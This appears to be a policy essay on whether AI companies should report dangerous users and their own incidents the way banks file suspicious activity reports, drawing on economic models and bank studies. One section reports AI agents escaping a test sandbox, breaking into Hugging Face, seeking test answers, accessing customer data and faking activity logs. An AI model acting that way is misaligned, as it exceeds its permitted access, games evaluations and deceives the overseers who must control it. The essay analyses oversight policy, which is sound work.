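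In the Tumbler Ridge case, the step that matters is the decision whether to report. If the province is right that reviewers wanted to tell the police and managers overruled them, an officer with final authority over reporting could have sent the report anyway. Giving that officer a personal legal duty to report, like the British nominated officer's, would also make it harder for a chief executive to block a report.

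But a lower reporting threshold would probably have mattered more than appointing the officer. OpenAI asked whether there was an imminent and credible plan, and an officer who asked the same question might have banned the account without reporting the user. British bank staff must report a possibility that is "more than fanciful". OpenAI considered calling the police about this user, so under the bank test it would almost certainly have had to report.

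British Columbia argues that a single call to the RCMP could have prevented the killings. It might have, but the police would have had to find the user, judge how dangerous the person was, and still be paying attention eight months later. An officer at OpenAI would have had no control over any of that. The officer also could not have acted on the second account unless a person or software had connected it with the first.

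### Should chatbot companies file SARs?

Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, wants lawmakers to make chatbot companies file suspicious activity reports, as banks do. He told the New York Times that the police, not company employees, should decide which threats are credible enough to investigate. When he worked at OpenAI, the team mainly told law enforcement about child sexual abuse material, which federal law requires companies to report.

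Marple argues that a chatbot company often has better evidence of a user's intentions than a search engine does. Someone who searches for "how to bomb" might be a student, a novelist or a terrorist, and the search reveals almost nothing else. A long conversation usually reveals much more, but it can still mislead, because people write fiction, indulge fantasies, or invent convincing threats to test how a chatbot responds.

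A bank-style rule would take some of this judgement away from the company, but somebody would still have to filter the alerts, as the nominated officer does. Sean Zadig, Yahoo's chief information security officer, said that filtering online threats involves finding out where the user lives, what they have posted before and on other platforms, and whether they seem to have the means to carry out the threat. Zadig's team includes people with law enforcement backgrounds who have experience of this, but a smaller AI company may have nobody with that experience.

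The rule would also have to change what companies may disclose. American privacy law generally stops technology companies from handing over users' conversations without a judge's permission, but it makes an exception for emergencies in which the provider reasonably believes someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI's question about an "imminent" threat closely resembles this exception. Companies can also rely on users' consent, usually through a privacy policy, though whether that is legally enough is often disputed. A duty to report on mere suspicion would need a clearer exception, along with something like the banks' safe harbour.

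Mike German, a former FBI agent who now works on civil liberties, objects that more reports could overwhelm the police, and says that reports are little use to them unless they are "timely, relevant and actionable". If one ChatGPT user in a million prompted a report each week, OpenAI alone would send 800 a week. A bank's SAR goes to a financial intelligence unit, whose staff can compare it with others before anyone sends it to a detective. Marple's proposal would need an equivalent unit, because a local police force that receives a worrying transcript has little to compare it with.

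This is a good argument against sending the police everything that the software flags. It is a weaker argument against reporting the Tumbler Ridge account, which human reviewers had already picked out. Nobody has published how many accounts OpenAI's investigators considered equally serious that year. The police could have looked at all of them if there were 20, but probably not if there were 20,000.

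OpenAI objects that a report may turn out to be unfounded, and that a police interrogation is distressing for the person reported. Banks face a milder version of this problem because a SAR about an innocent customer usually sits in a database and the customer never hears of it. But a report that somebody may be about to kill people is only useful if the police act on it, perhaps by visiting a teenager who was writing a horror story.

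### How a user report becomes a self-report

Marple also gave a less flattering reason for OpenAI's reluctance, which is that reporting a dangerous conversation to the police would reveal what the chatbot said in it. Marple said that in a discussion of a mass shooting, the chatbot might be offering "strategically valuable" scenarios.

A bank's report on a customer is less likely to expose the bank's own failures. The florist's bank accepted cash and sent wires, as it does for all its customers. An AI company may have to hand over pages of its product's replies, and if those replies encouraged the user, the report is also evidence that the company's safeguards failed. This risk does not always stop companies from sharing conversations. For example, OpenAI gave the soldier's to the Las Vegas police after the explosion.

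The lawsuits show how large the risk is. British Columbia accuses OpenAI of failing to warn the police. It also accuses the company of aiding and abetting a mass shooting, designing a defective product, and giving ChatGPT back to someone it had already banned for violent misuse. These further claims depend partly on what the chatbot wrote. A lawyer advising OpenAI in June 2025 only on avoiding liability would have had reasons both for and against reporting.

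An officer who decides whether to report a user would therefore need some independence from the people responsible for the product, even though the report is supposed to be about the user.

### Would reporting make companies agents of the state?

Zadig disagrees with Marple for a constitutional reason. Zadig argues that if the law forced technology companies to do law enforcement's work, they might become agents of the government, and the investigations they now carry out voluntarily might become unreasonable searches.

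The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches by the government. It doesn't restrict a private company that decides on its own to check its users' messages. But if the government pushes the company into searching, for example through a law meant to catch dangerous people, a court may treat the search as the government's own, and a defendant can ask the court to throw out the evidence the company found.

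*Balancing Safety and Privacy* (JP de Mello Barreto, 2025), an essay for the Institute for Law & AI, examines two American reporting regimes that have survived challenges of this kind. Under the law on child sexual abuse material, an online service must report any such material it finds to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, but it has no duty to look for it. Appeals courts have upheld the law for this reason. In *United States v. Rosenow*, the Ninth Circuit held that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching", because companies remain free not to search their users' data.

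In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld the Bank Secrecy Act's requirements that banks keep records and report transactions above certain amounts. Under the act, the government still needed legal process to see the records. The rules covered particular kinds of transaction and were clearly connected to law enforcement.

That ruling came 18 years before Congress authorised suspicious transaction reports, so it did not directly endorse them. SARs also go further than the rules the court upheld, since a bank must give the supporting documents to investigators without a court order. A better explanation of why banks can do this is probably *United States v. Miller* (1976), in which the Supreme Court held that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to a third party, such as a bank.

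Conversations with a chatbot are also information that people give to a company, but courts have become more protective of digital records. In 2010 a federal appeals court gave emails more protection than ordinary business records, and in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Supreme Court extended protection to the location data that phone companies hold. De Mello Barreto draws three considerations from *Carpenter*: how revealing the data is, how much it covers, and whether people can avoid creating it. People may tell a chatbot about their illnesses, their marriage and thoughts they have told nobody else, which reveals a good deal more than a bank statement does. They still choose what to type, which weakens the case for protection on the third point, but this could change as AI becomes part of ordinary work software.

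Zadig is therefore probably right about a complete copy of the bank system. American examiners check whether a bank's monitoring is good enough, and a law that made AI companies monitor private conversations to a government standard would look much more like mandated searching. Marple's proposal would be safer if it required companies to report only threats they had already found. Courts would still have to extend the reasoning in *Rosenow* from illegal images, which a reviewer can usually recognise on sight, to threats, which are harder to define and require a guess about what somebody will do.

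The constitutional question wasn't what stopped OpenAI from reporting a user in June 2025. The company was already monitoring voluntarily, the user was in Canada, and the RCMP would have received the report.

The safer kind of law, which requires a company to report only what it finds, lets the company avoid reporting by not looking. De Mello Barreto gives the example of Meta, which reports abuse material it finds on public Facebook feeds but cannot see what people send through WhatsApp, where encryption is the default. AI companies could also limit what they see, for instance by running models on users' devices.

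Lior worries about the same thing and suggests a narrow duty to warn, which would apply only after software has flagged a user and people have reviewed the case. This would have covered Tumbler Ridge without sending police alerts that no one had reviewed. But a company could escape the duty by letting software ban users without human review. Successful lawsuits might also discourage human review, because the negligence claims against OpenAI depend on what its staff knew.

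### The attack on Hugging Face

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the attackers were its own agents, which it had been testing internally for hacking ability. They ran on one of its existing models and a more capable unreleased one. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the state's later lawsuit, about 700 agents took part and the attack lasted two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents seemed to be looking for the answers to the test, and that they had accessed five customer datasets.

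KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack on its own, days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own testing. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that somebody had alerted the FBI by the time OpenAI noticed.

OpenAI told the public about the attack and spoke to law enforcement, but SB 53 apparently didn't require it to report the attack to California. On August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The agency later said the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

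Nobody had been hurt, so the only kind of critical safety incident that could apply was deception by a model. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined each element of that category in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and found them all uncertain. For example, nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing, so it was unclear whether they had deceived the company. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, later found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which makes deception much easier to argue.

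Another element was whether the incident fell outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour. KQED thought the law's exception for tests plainly covered it. Arnold and Llerena thought it arguably did not, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking in a closed environment and had not planned an attack on a real company. Their reading is better because the exception applies only to tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself. The hardest element was whether the incident showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe, given that it had caused no injuries and limited financial harm.

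Arnold and Llerena's broader complaint is that a company may have to investigate before it can answer these questions, even though a report is meant to start an investigation. Bank law avoids this problem by requiring only suspicion for a report. If the same rule applied to AI agents, OpenAI would have had to report as soon as it had grounds to suspect that agents were getting onto the internet without permission, whatever they were doing there.

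### What happened after OpenAI disclosed it

In August a group of state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, including those on how it discovered the incident, any internal investigation, and earlier intrusions by its models, according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*. Alabama announced a subpoena on August 24. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that California opened an investigation and served its own subpoena in September, and that a public interest law group filed a separate suit.

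California sued OpenAI on November 16. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, the company "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped the test environment and were misusing other people's computing resources. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and refused to give investigators details of all the incidents it knew about. The state says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Only 27 of these incidents were public, according to Xinhua's account of the complaint.

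No court has yet ruled on these allegations. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). He added that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI over something every major AI lab had identified. OpenAI has also publicly called for a stronger SB 53.

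Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed incidents. In July, before Meta's disclosure, KQED noted that Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI had revealed no similar escapes, though that did not mean none had happened.

California is suing under its consumer protection and public nuisance laws, not for failing to report under SB 53. It wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make the company pay $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, return money it obtained improperly and give up related profits. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalty would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But a court could count violations differently, for example by the number of customers misled, and the orders could cost far more than the penalties.

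All this gives other companies a reason to keep quiet. Arnold and Llerena warned in July that as long as reporting is mostly voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that don't. But keeping quiet is also risky, as California's allegation that OpenAI misled the public shows. A company that publishes 27 incidents and hides another 50 may later have to explain the omission.

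The July announcement also does not prove that companies will report on themselves. Hugging Face knew about the attack, had already announced it and, according to California's account of what OpenAI says, told OpenAI about it, so saying nothing would have been risky. A better test is whether a company reports an incident that has no outside victim and that only a few engineers see, such as an agent getting into the company's own systems.

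The bank safe harbour wouldn't help much when an AI company reports its own failure, because it covers only private lawsuits over the report itself. Such a company mostly has to fear lawsuits over the failure, brought by the government or the people it harmed. Some of the authorities that receive the reports, such as the attorney general of Illinois, may also sue.

### What an officer could have changed before the attack

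A designated officer could not have stopped or reported the attack while it was happening, because OpenAI did not know about it. The officer depends on what staff and software pass on, and in July they had nothing to pass on until Hugging Face contacted OpenAI. Better monitoring might have helped at this stage.

An officer might have helped more in the weeks before the attack. OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May, according to Mission Local. Suppose three teams each saw an agent reach a website that should have been off limits, blamed a fault in the test, and fixed the fault. An officer who received all three reports might have seen that the environment was not secure, much as the bank's officer can connect the florist's deposits at four branches. If that officer could also pause the test, the attack might not have happened. Bank officers have no similar power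 over the rest of the bank's business, so the AI officer would have a second job besides handling reports.

California's phrase "ignored or missed" leaves open whether anyone recognised the signs. If employees did, but thought the signs were somebody else's problem or told a manager who was in a hurry, a duty to pass them to an officer could have made a large difference. The duty would not have helped if nobody recognised the signs, because nobody would have known to report them.

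The public evidence doesn't settle this. OpenAI allowed researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, but their access covered only June 26 to July 13, well after the first irregular activity. Mission Local reports that the researchers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. They could explain a good deal about what the agents did, but much less about who inside OpenAI knew what in May.

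Even an officer who had understood the warnings would have had no clear duty to tell the state. Under SB 53, an agent's unauthorised internet access is not reportable by itself. An officer who reported it anyway would have been volunteering evidence against their employer, which a bank's nominated officer rarely has to do. A bank can also keep a SAR about its own president from the president, but it is harder for an AI company to find uninvolved people to handle a report about a training programme that most of the company works on.

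A report after July 21 would have achieved little, because California already knew about the attack and SB 53 requires only a short, plain statement. But if an officer had been recording each loss of control and reporting it to Cal OES, the state could have known about dozens of other incidents without a subpoena.

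## Do penalties for not reporting produce too many reports?

Fining companies for not reporting is the obvious way to make them report more. Banks have faced such fines for decades, and some economists and officials think the fines encourage banks to file reports just to protect themselves, leaving investigators to find the serious cases among thousands of trivial ones.

In *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, Takáts (2006) built the first formal model of how penalties for not reporting can produce too many reports. The title refers to the fable of the boy who raised so many false alarms that nobody came when there was a real wolf. In the model, high enough fines make bank reports worthless.

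### How fines can make reports worthless

The model has a bank, a government and a single transaction that may be money laundering. The bank can pay to monitor the transaction, which gives it a high or low signal. A high signal means laundering is more likely, but the bank is never certain. The bank then decides whether to file a report, which also costs money. The government sees only whether there is a report, and decides how hard to investigate. It fines the bank if it proves laundering that the bank did not report, but never for reporting an innocent customer.

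Takáts assumes that a short report cannot convey everything the bank knows, so the government can't tell a strong suspicion from a weak one. No one can reconstruct later how suspicious the transaction looked at the time, so it is hard to punish a bank for reporting a weak suspicion.

The bank's behavior depends on the size of the fine. If the fine is low, the bank would rather risk it than pay for monitoring, and it reports nothing. With a moderate fine, it monitors and reports only when the signal is high, which is what the government wants. With a very high fine, it reports every transaction, so the government learns nothing from the reports and prosecutes as much laundering as it would have without them. Society is then worse off than with no fines, because the bank has spent money on monitoring and paperwork.

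### When is it worth filing a report?

A simple rule lies behind this result. Let *p* be the probability that a transaction is criminal, *F* the fine for not reporting a crime, and *c* the cost of filing a report. Suppose for now that the government eventually discovers every crime. Filing costs the bank *c* for certain, and staying silent costs it *F* with probability *p*. The bank therefore files when

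*p* × *F* > *c*

or, put another way, when *p* is greater than *c*/*F*. If the fine becomes ten times as large, the bank will report customers who are a tenth as suspicious. If the government discovers only some unreported crimes, the bank multiplies the left side by the chance of discovery, so a 50% chance has the same effect as halving the fine.

Suppose a bank's monitoring software produces 10,000 alerts. Of these, 100 have a 20% chance of involving crime, 900 have a 2% chance, and the other 9,000 have a 0.2% chance. Filing a report costs the bank $100. The authority that receives the reports has time to read 500.

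| Fine | Bank files if the chance of crime is above | Reports | Expected crimes in them | Found by reading 500 at random | Found by reading the 500 most suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,500 | 4% | 100 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| $10,000 | 1% | 1,000 | 38 | 19 | 28 |
| $100,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 56 | 3 | 28 |

With the lowest fine, the authority reads all 100 reports and finds about 20 crimes. The middle fine nearly doubles the crimes in the reports, but the authority reads only half of the reports and finds about 19 crimes. With the highest fine, the reports contain every crime the software flagged, but the authority reads only one report in twenty and finds about three crimes. The bank also spends $1 million on filing, compared with $10,000 under the lowest fine.

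The last column shows how much this depends on the authority reading reports at random. If it could rank them perfectly, it would read the 100 best and 400 of the next 900, and find about 28 crimes under either higher fine. The extra reports would then not harm the investigation, though the bank would still have paid for them.

Real ranking would fall in between. If software picked out half of the 100 most suspicious cases and the authority chose the rest of its 500 at random, the authority would find about 23 crimes among 1,000 reports and 12 among 10,000. Better sorting therefore reduces the loss from excessive reporting but doesn't remove it.

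### Lower fines or a fee for filing

Takáts's first remedy is to reduce the fines. The fines punish banks that inform the government honestly, so raising them mainly changes what the banks report. Economists often argue for heavy penalties for a different reason, which is that they deter criminals.

The second remedy is to charge banks for each report. In the example with the $100,000 fine, a fee of $900 would raise the total cost of filing to $1,000, and the bank would again report only customers with more than a 1% chance of being criminals. Takáts argues that each report makes the others less valuable, and that a fee makes the bank account for this. The government could return the money to the banking industry as a whole, as long as a bank that files more still pays more.

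A fee may be necessary because the fine has to make the bank monitor as well as report. If monitoring is expensive and filing is cheap, any fine large enough to make the bank monitor will also make it report everything. In the model, a suitable fine exists only if

*m* ≤ *c* × (1 − α)(2δ − 1) / (1 − δ)

where *m* is the cost of monitoring, α is the share of transactions that are laundering, and δ is the probability that the signal is right. Suppose that one transaction in ten is laundering. If the signal is right 90% of the time, monitoring can cost up to 7.2 times as much as filing. If it is right only 60% of the time, the limit falls to 0.45 times the cost of filing. A low signal then gives the bank little reassurance, so it reports those transactions too.

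Software that lowers the cost of writing reports can therefore worsen over-reporting. Takáts warned in 2006 that new technology would probably reduce filing costs, so governments might need to introduce or raise reporting fees.

The model also implies that fines should fall when money laundering becomes more harmful. A government more worried about laundering will investigate more, so it is more likely to catch a bank that failed to report. This puts more pressure on the bank to report even if the fine stays the same. By this reasoning, the larger fines that followed the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 were an understandable mistake. Takáts also suggests promising banks with good reporting records no fines for a set period.

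### What happened in the United States

Takáts compared American fines, reports and prosecutions from 1996, when banks began filing SARs in their present form, to 2004. FinCEN's fines for failures to file rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $24.5 million in 2003 and $35 million in 2004.

The annual number of reports from banks and other deposit-taking institutions also rose, by an average of 20,381 a year from 1997 to 2000 and 44,531 a year from 2001 to 2004. But federal cases in which money laundering was the most serious charge peaked in 1999 and then declined, while estimates of the amount of money laundered stayed at about 8% of GDP.

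The model predicts this pattern when fines are too high, but the pattern is weak evidence that fines were the cause. The figures are national totals for a few years, with no comparison group of banks whose fines stayed the same. Prosecutors may have had other priorities after September 11, 2001. The figures also leave out convictions where laundering was not the most serious charge, so a SAR could have led to a conviction for fraud or drug dealing that was not counted. Takáts describes the evidence as scattered and the policy proposals as suggestions for debate.

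Fox, FinCEN's director at the time, gave a more direct explanation in the 2004 speech, saying that banks often filed so much on the advice of their lawyers or risk managers. One institution had just agreed to forfeit $40 million in a criminal case in Mississippi over missing and inaccurate reports. Fox worried that if banks came to expect prosecution for ordinary compliance failures, they would report anything unusual. Fox also complained that other banks heard little about an enforcement case beyond the name of the bank, the size of the penalty and a vague description of what it had done wrong.

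Fox also blamed bank examiners. FinCEN had heard too many stories of examiners judging a bank by comparing the number of reports it filed with the number filed by banks of similar size. Takáts's model doesn't include this kind of pressure, and lower fines would not remove it. A bank whose examiner compares totals has a reason to file a weak report even if nobody would punish it for leaving that one out.

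Fox did not say how many reports were defensive. But as director of FinCEN, the agency that received the reports, he had little obvious reason to complain about getting too many, and he put part of the blame on the government's enforcement, including FinCEN's.

### Italian banks after an inspection

A study of Italian banks gives better and more encouraging evidence on what happens when a regulator pressures a bank. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) used confidential data on 736 banks in 2012 and 2013. The Bank of Italy or the country's financial intelligence unit inspected 325 of them during those two years, and 192 inspections led to disciplinary action.

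The researchers compared how reports changed at inspected banks, from the quarters before an inspection to the quarters after, with how they changed at uninspected banks. This method, called difference-in-differences, should cancel out anything that affected all banks alike, such as a national rise in crime. Because regulators don't choose banks to inspect at random, the researchers also gave more weight to uninspected banks that resembled the inspected ones in size, region, type and earlier reporting.

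After an inspection, banks filed about 18% more reports. The Italian data include two measures of each report's quality, a risk rating from the bank and another from the intelligence unit. By the unit's ratings, an inspected bank filed about 1.6 more low-risk reports and 1.7 more high-risk reports per quarter. The share of high-risk reports did not change significantly. If the banks had filed more reports only out of fear, most of the extra ones should have been weak.

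The increase came mainly from banks that had faced disciplinary action. Inspections without disciplinary action had no clear effect on the number of reports. There were too few cases to separate the types of disciplinary action, which ranged from a letter of reprimand to a proposed fine, so the study can't show whether a fine increases reporting more than a letter does.

A later version, *Anti-money-laundering oversight and banks' reporting of suspicious transactions* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2024), added data on what investigators did with the reports. The increase also included reports relevant to investigations. It found suggestive evidence that banks had tried harder and become better at screening.

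These results are consistent with Takáts's model, in which raising a fine from a low level produces more reports and more prosecutions, and the damage begins only when the fine becomes excessive. Italian banks in 2012 may have been under too little pressure, in which case more would help. The study also measures the effect of an inspection soon afterwards, not the effect of years under the threat of very large penalties. Still, it shows that extra pressure on banks need not produce mostly useless reports.

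The kind of pressure authorities put on banks may matter as much as the amount. Gara and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Brigitte Unger and Frans van Waarden that compared the Netherlands and the United States, which had both moved from fixed reporting rules to rules based on risk. Reports became more informative in the Netherlands, where the authorities relied more on educating banks. The United States relied more on harsh sanctions, and banks there filed more reports without making them more informative.

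### Fear, more crime or better detection?

A rise in reports can have causes other than fear of penalties. If crime rises and banks keep the same standards, they will file more reports of the same quality. If banks get better at detecting crime, they will file more good reports even when crime is constant. Fear should mostly add weak reports, so the share of good ones should fall.

The law can also change who has to report. In the American data, total SAR filings grew by about 20,000 a year before September 2001 and 121,000 a year afterwards, but Takáts attributes much of the difference to new rules covering businesses such as casinos and money transmitters. The comparison above therefore uses only deposit-taking institutions. Even the early growth in their filings partly reflects banks setting up new reporting systems.

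Takáts's data account for changes in crime only by relying on estimates that laundering was stable, which are hard to verify because laundering is secret. The data also contain little about detection. The Italian study handles both problems better because it compares banks in the same country at the same time and has a rating for each report. But if a bank's detection improved, its share of good reports could stay stable even while fear of penalties drove some of its reporting. Fear and better detection probably both contribute to most large increases in reports, and a regulator who sees only the totals cannot separate them.

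### Germany punishes a firm for weak reports

German firms have usually had more reason to worry about reporting too little than too much. On March 6, 2025, the financial regulator, BaFin, published a sanction against a payment company that had regularly filed "unsubstantiated" reports. According to *“Unsubstantiated” suspicious transaction reports*, an alert from the law firm White & Case, this was the first time BaFin had punished a firm for sending too many unfiltered reports. It had punished firms several times for filing late.

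BaFin treated the weak reports as evidence that the company lacked a proper system for detecting suspicious transactions. It did not disclose its precise reasons, so other firms cannot tell how many weak reports would be too many. Its approach does avoid one difficulty in Takáts's model, which is that it may be impossible to prove a bank had no real suspicion about a particular customer. A regulator that sees hundreds of poor reports can still reasonably conclude that the firm isn't filtering them.

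Firms can still be penalized for failing to report promptly. Germany's reporting threshold is very low, and BaFin says that a firm need not establish whether the facts amount to a crime. BaFin fined J.P. Morgan SE €45 million for systematically failing to file reports promptly in 2021 and 2022, and the fine became final in October 2025, according to Finextra, a financial news site. A compliance officer who reads about both cases may conclude that, if in doubt, it is still safer to file.

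In *Verdachtsmeldepflicht auf wesentliche Vorgänge begrenzen* (2026), Genossenschaftsverband Bayern, an association of German cooperative banks, blames the broad reporting duty and the threat of high fines for the large number of reports about trivial matters. Germany's financial intelligence unit received 374,693 reports in 2025. The association wants banks to report only when there is an initial suspicion of a serious crime. Its members would save money from this change, but its explanation for the excess reports is the same as Takáts's.

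### American regulators try to reduce filing

The United States has not punished excess in this way, but has mostly tried to persuade banks that they can safely do less. In October 2025, FinCEN and the bank regulators issued guidance that a bank does not have to conduct a separate review after filing a SAR to see whether the suspicious activity has continued. FinCEN had suggested in 2000 that banks file again at least every 90 days if the activity continued, and over the years people came to treat this as a duty to keep reviewing the customer. In FinCEN's announcement of the guidance, John K. Hurley, a senior Treasury official, said that SARs should give law enforcement the most useful information without "overwhelming the system with noise".

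The filing rule above leaves out the cost of deciding not to file, so the guidance's clarification that banks need not record that decision could matter more than it seems to. Suppose that in the earlier example the fine is $10,000 and a report costs $100, but a note justifying the decision not to report costs $90. Filing then costs the bank only $10 more than not filing, so it will report anyone with more than a 0.1% chance of being a criminal. All 10,000 alerts become reports, as they did with a fine of $100,000. Without the note, the bank files 1,000. A regulator can therefore reduce defensive reporting without changing the fines, by making it easy to close a harmless case.

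The guidance did not change the law, and a nervous bank may keep reporting as before. FinCEN's April 2026 proposal to concentrate on significant or systemic failures would go further. It also accepts that no bank can detect and report every illicit transaction, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*. A bank that missed one suspicious customer would have less to fear, which is close to Takáts's first remedy. FinCEN (2026) says the aim is to let institutions concentrate on higher-risk areas.

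The consultancy K2 Integrity points out that the proposal would not change the SAR requirements themselves. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the department was considering higher reporting thresholds for banks and might take into account how long a bank had known a customer (PYMNTS, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*, 2026). Higher thresholds would remove some reports regardless of what banks feared, but they would also remove reports of small payments that matter, such as those that fund terrorism.

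### Would AI companies report too much about themselves?

American AI laws resemble Takáts's model in that they penalise large developers for not reporting but penalise nobody for reporting too much. The reports can also be very short.

AI companies are very different from banks in other ways. Few are large enough for the penalties to apply. California alleges about 80 losses of control at OpenAI. If five companies each sent the state that many reports a year, an official would have 400 to read, or fewer than two per working day. The state could also phone the company about any unclear report.

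AI companies also have less reason to report defensively because, under the law, most kinds of critical safety incident must involve harm. A company is far more likely to know whether somebody has died than a bank is to know whether a customer is a criminal. Deception by a model is the only kind of incident that could easily leave a company unsure whether to report.

The biggest difference is how much filing a report can hurt the filer. A bank's report is about somebody else and takes an hour or two of staff time, whereas an AI company that reports its own failure may bring on an investigation and lawsuits. For example, a company might have an incident with a 50% chance of counting as reportable. If it stays silent, the state has a 10% chance of finding out. The company will face $5 million in legal costs if it reports the incident or if the state finds out.

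If the company reports, it pays $5 million. If it stays silent, it has a 10% chance of paying the same $5 million, an expected cost of $500,000. It also risks California's maximum fine of $1 million, which adds only $50,000 after allowing for both probabilities. The total expected cost of staying silent is therefore $550,000, so a company that cared only about money would not report.

The company would report only if the fine exceeded $90 million. European fines can be that large. A company with $10 billion in worldwide turnover could be fined up to $300 million under the 3% limit, although the European duty covers a different set of incidents. Raising the chance of discovery could also lead the company to report. With California's $1 million fine, it would report if that chance were above about 91%. The chance might be that high when an outside victim already knows what happened, as Hugging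 Face did, but not when the only witnesses are a few engineers. Whistleblowers and outside auditors could therefore encourage self-reports more than a moderately larger fine would.

Larger fines for not reporting might also discourage companies from looking for incidents, unless somebody checks their monitoring separately. In Takáts's model, banks monitor because a bank that doesn't can still be fined when the government uncovers laundering. But under California's law, a company that looks less carefully discovers less, and so has less to report.

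Companies reporting on themselves are more likely to under-report than over-report. A fee for each report would make this worse, and so would a penalty like BaFin's for weak reports. A company that files only two or three reports a year has no long record for a regulator to judge, and a sanction over one poor report would teach it not to report next time.

### Would they report too much about their users?

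Reports about users are much more likely to follow Takáts's model. A chatbot company may have hundreds of millions of users, the signs of danger are ambiguous, and it is hard to prove later how a conversation looked to the person who reviewed it. There is no fine for failing to report threats of violence, but the lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting could have a similar effect.

Suppose a company expects to pay $100 million in damages if it fails to report a user who later kills people, and sending a report to the police costs $500 in staff time. To minimize its expected costs, it should report any user with more than a 1 in 200,000 chance of carrying out an attack. That might include almost everyone who writes something violent, even novelists. If the company also expects each report to cost it $50,000 in lost business or legal trouble over what its chatbot wrote, the threshold rises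 to about 1 in 2,000. Among users just above that threshold, it would still report about 2,000 harmless people for each real attacker.

OpenAI did the opposite in June 2025, when it banned the future Tumbler Ridge shooter and told nobody. This doesn't contradict the prediction, because the company had not yet faced those lawsuits. Whether companies now report too many users will depend partly on how the courts decide the cases. A new law that imposed heavy fines for missing a dangerous user and did nothing to discourage weak reports would push them further towards reporting everyone.

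AI companies could at least send more informative reports than the ones in the model. They could attach the relevant part of the conversation and grade the danger, which would help the authority decide what to read first. The authority should probably be careful with such grades, though. In the Italian data, banks labelled a larger share of their reports as high-risk after an inspection, but the intelligence unit's own ratings showed no significant change. Gara and colleagues thought that the banks might sincerely have seen more risk or wanted to look more diligent. An AI company under the same pressure could mark every report as urgent.

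BaFin's approach would suit user reports better than self-reports. A company that files hundreds of user reports a month gives a regulator enough to sample, and the regulator could check whether anyone had reviewed them before they were filed.

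## How useful are the reports that are filed?

Whether banks report too much depends on how useful the reports are to investigators, and estimates of that vary widely. In one survey, the typical large American bank heard from law enforcement about only 4% of its SARs. In another, 72% of federal investigators had used bank reports in their investigations. Both figures can be right, because the first is a share of reports and the second is a share of investigators.

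### Four ways to measure a report's value

Whether a SAR is useful depends on how you measure usefulness. Suppose the SAR about the Ohio florist reaches FinCEN on July 31 and nobody ever contacts the bank about it. Two years later, an investigator looking into the overseas company searches FinCEN's database, finds the SAR and adds the florist to a list of people to interview. The police eventually arrest somebody else, based on evidence from a wiretap.

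| Measure | Result for the florist's SAR | What the measure misses |
|---|---|---|
| Law enforcement contacts the bank | Not useful | Reports that investigators use without contacting the bank |
| Investigators open the report in a search | Useful | Whether opening it made any difference |
| Arrests and convictions | Probably not useful | Reports that only supplied a lead, or that cleared somebody |
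| A reader grades the report | Useful, if the bank explained its suspicion well | Whether the police needed the information |

### How often do investigators follow up?

The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* surveyed 19 member banks, each with about $50 billion or more in assets. In 2017 these banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports (SARs). Among the banks that tracked law enforcement inquiries, a median of 4% of SARs led to one. Because 4% is a median across banks, multiplying it by 640,000 would not give the total number of inquiries.

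The Bank Policy Institute (2024) describes itself as a research and advocacy group that represents banks, which would save money if they had to file fewer reports. The figure may still be right, but it covers only very large banks that chose to keep count. It also leaves out any use of a report that the bank can't see, such as when an investigator finds all the necessary facts in the SAR and has no reason to call.

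*From Suspicion to Action*, a 2017 report by Europol, the European Union's police agency, examines how useful the reports are to authorities. Financial intelligence units in the EU received almost a million reports in 2014, and authorities investigated only about 10% of them further, according to TaxLive, a Dutch tax news site. Britain and the Netherlands received over 65% of the reports, so the 10% figure depends heavily on what those two countries count as a report and as an investigation.

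The 10% had hardly changed since 2006, even though the number of reports kept rising. If the additional reports had been mostly worthless, the percentage should have fallen, unless investigators had also become less selective. The stable percentage is therefore weak evidence that the average report had not become much less useful as reporting grew.

### Reports that investigators find later

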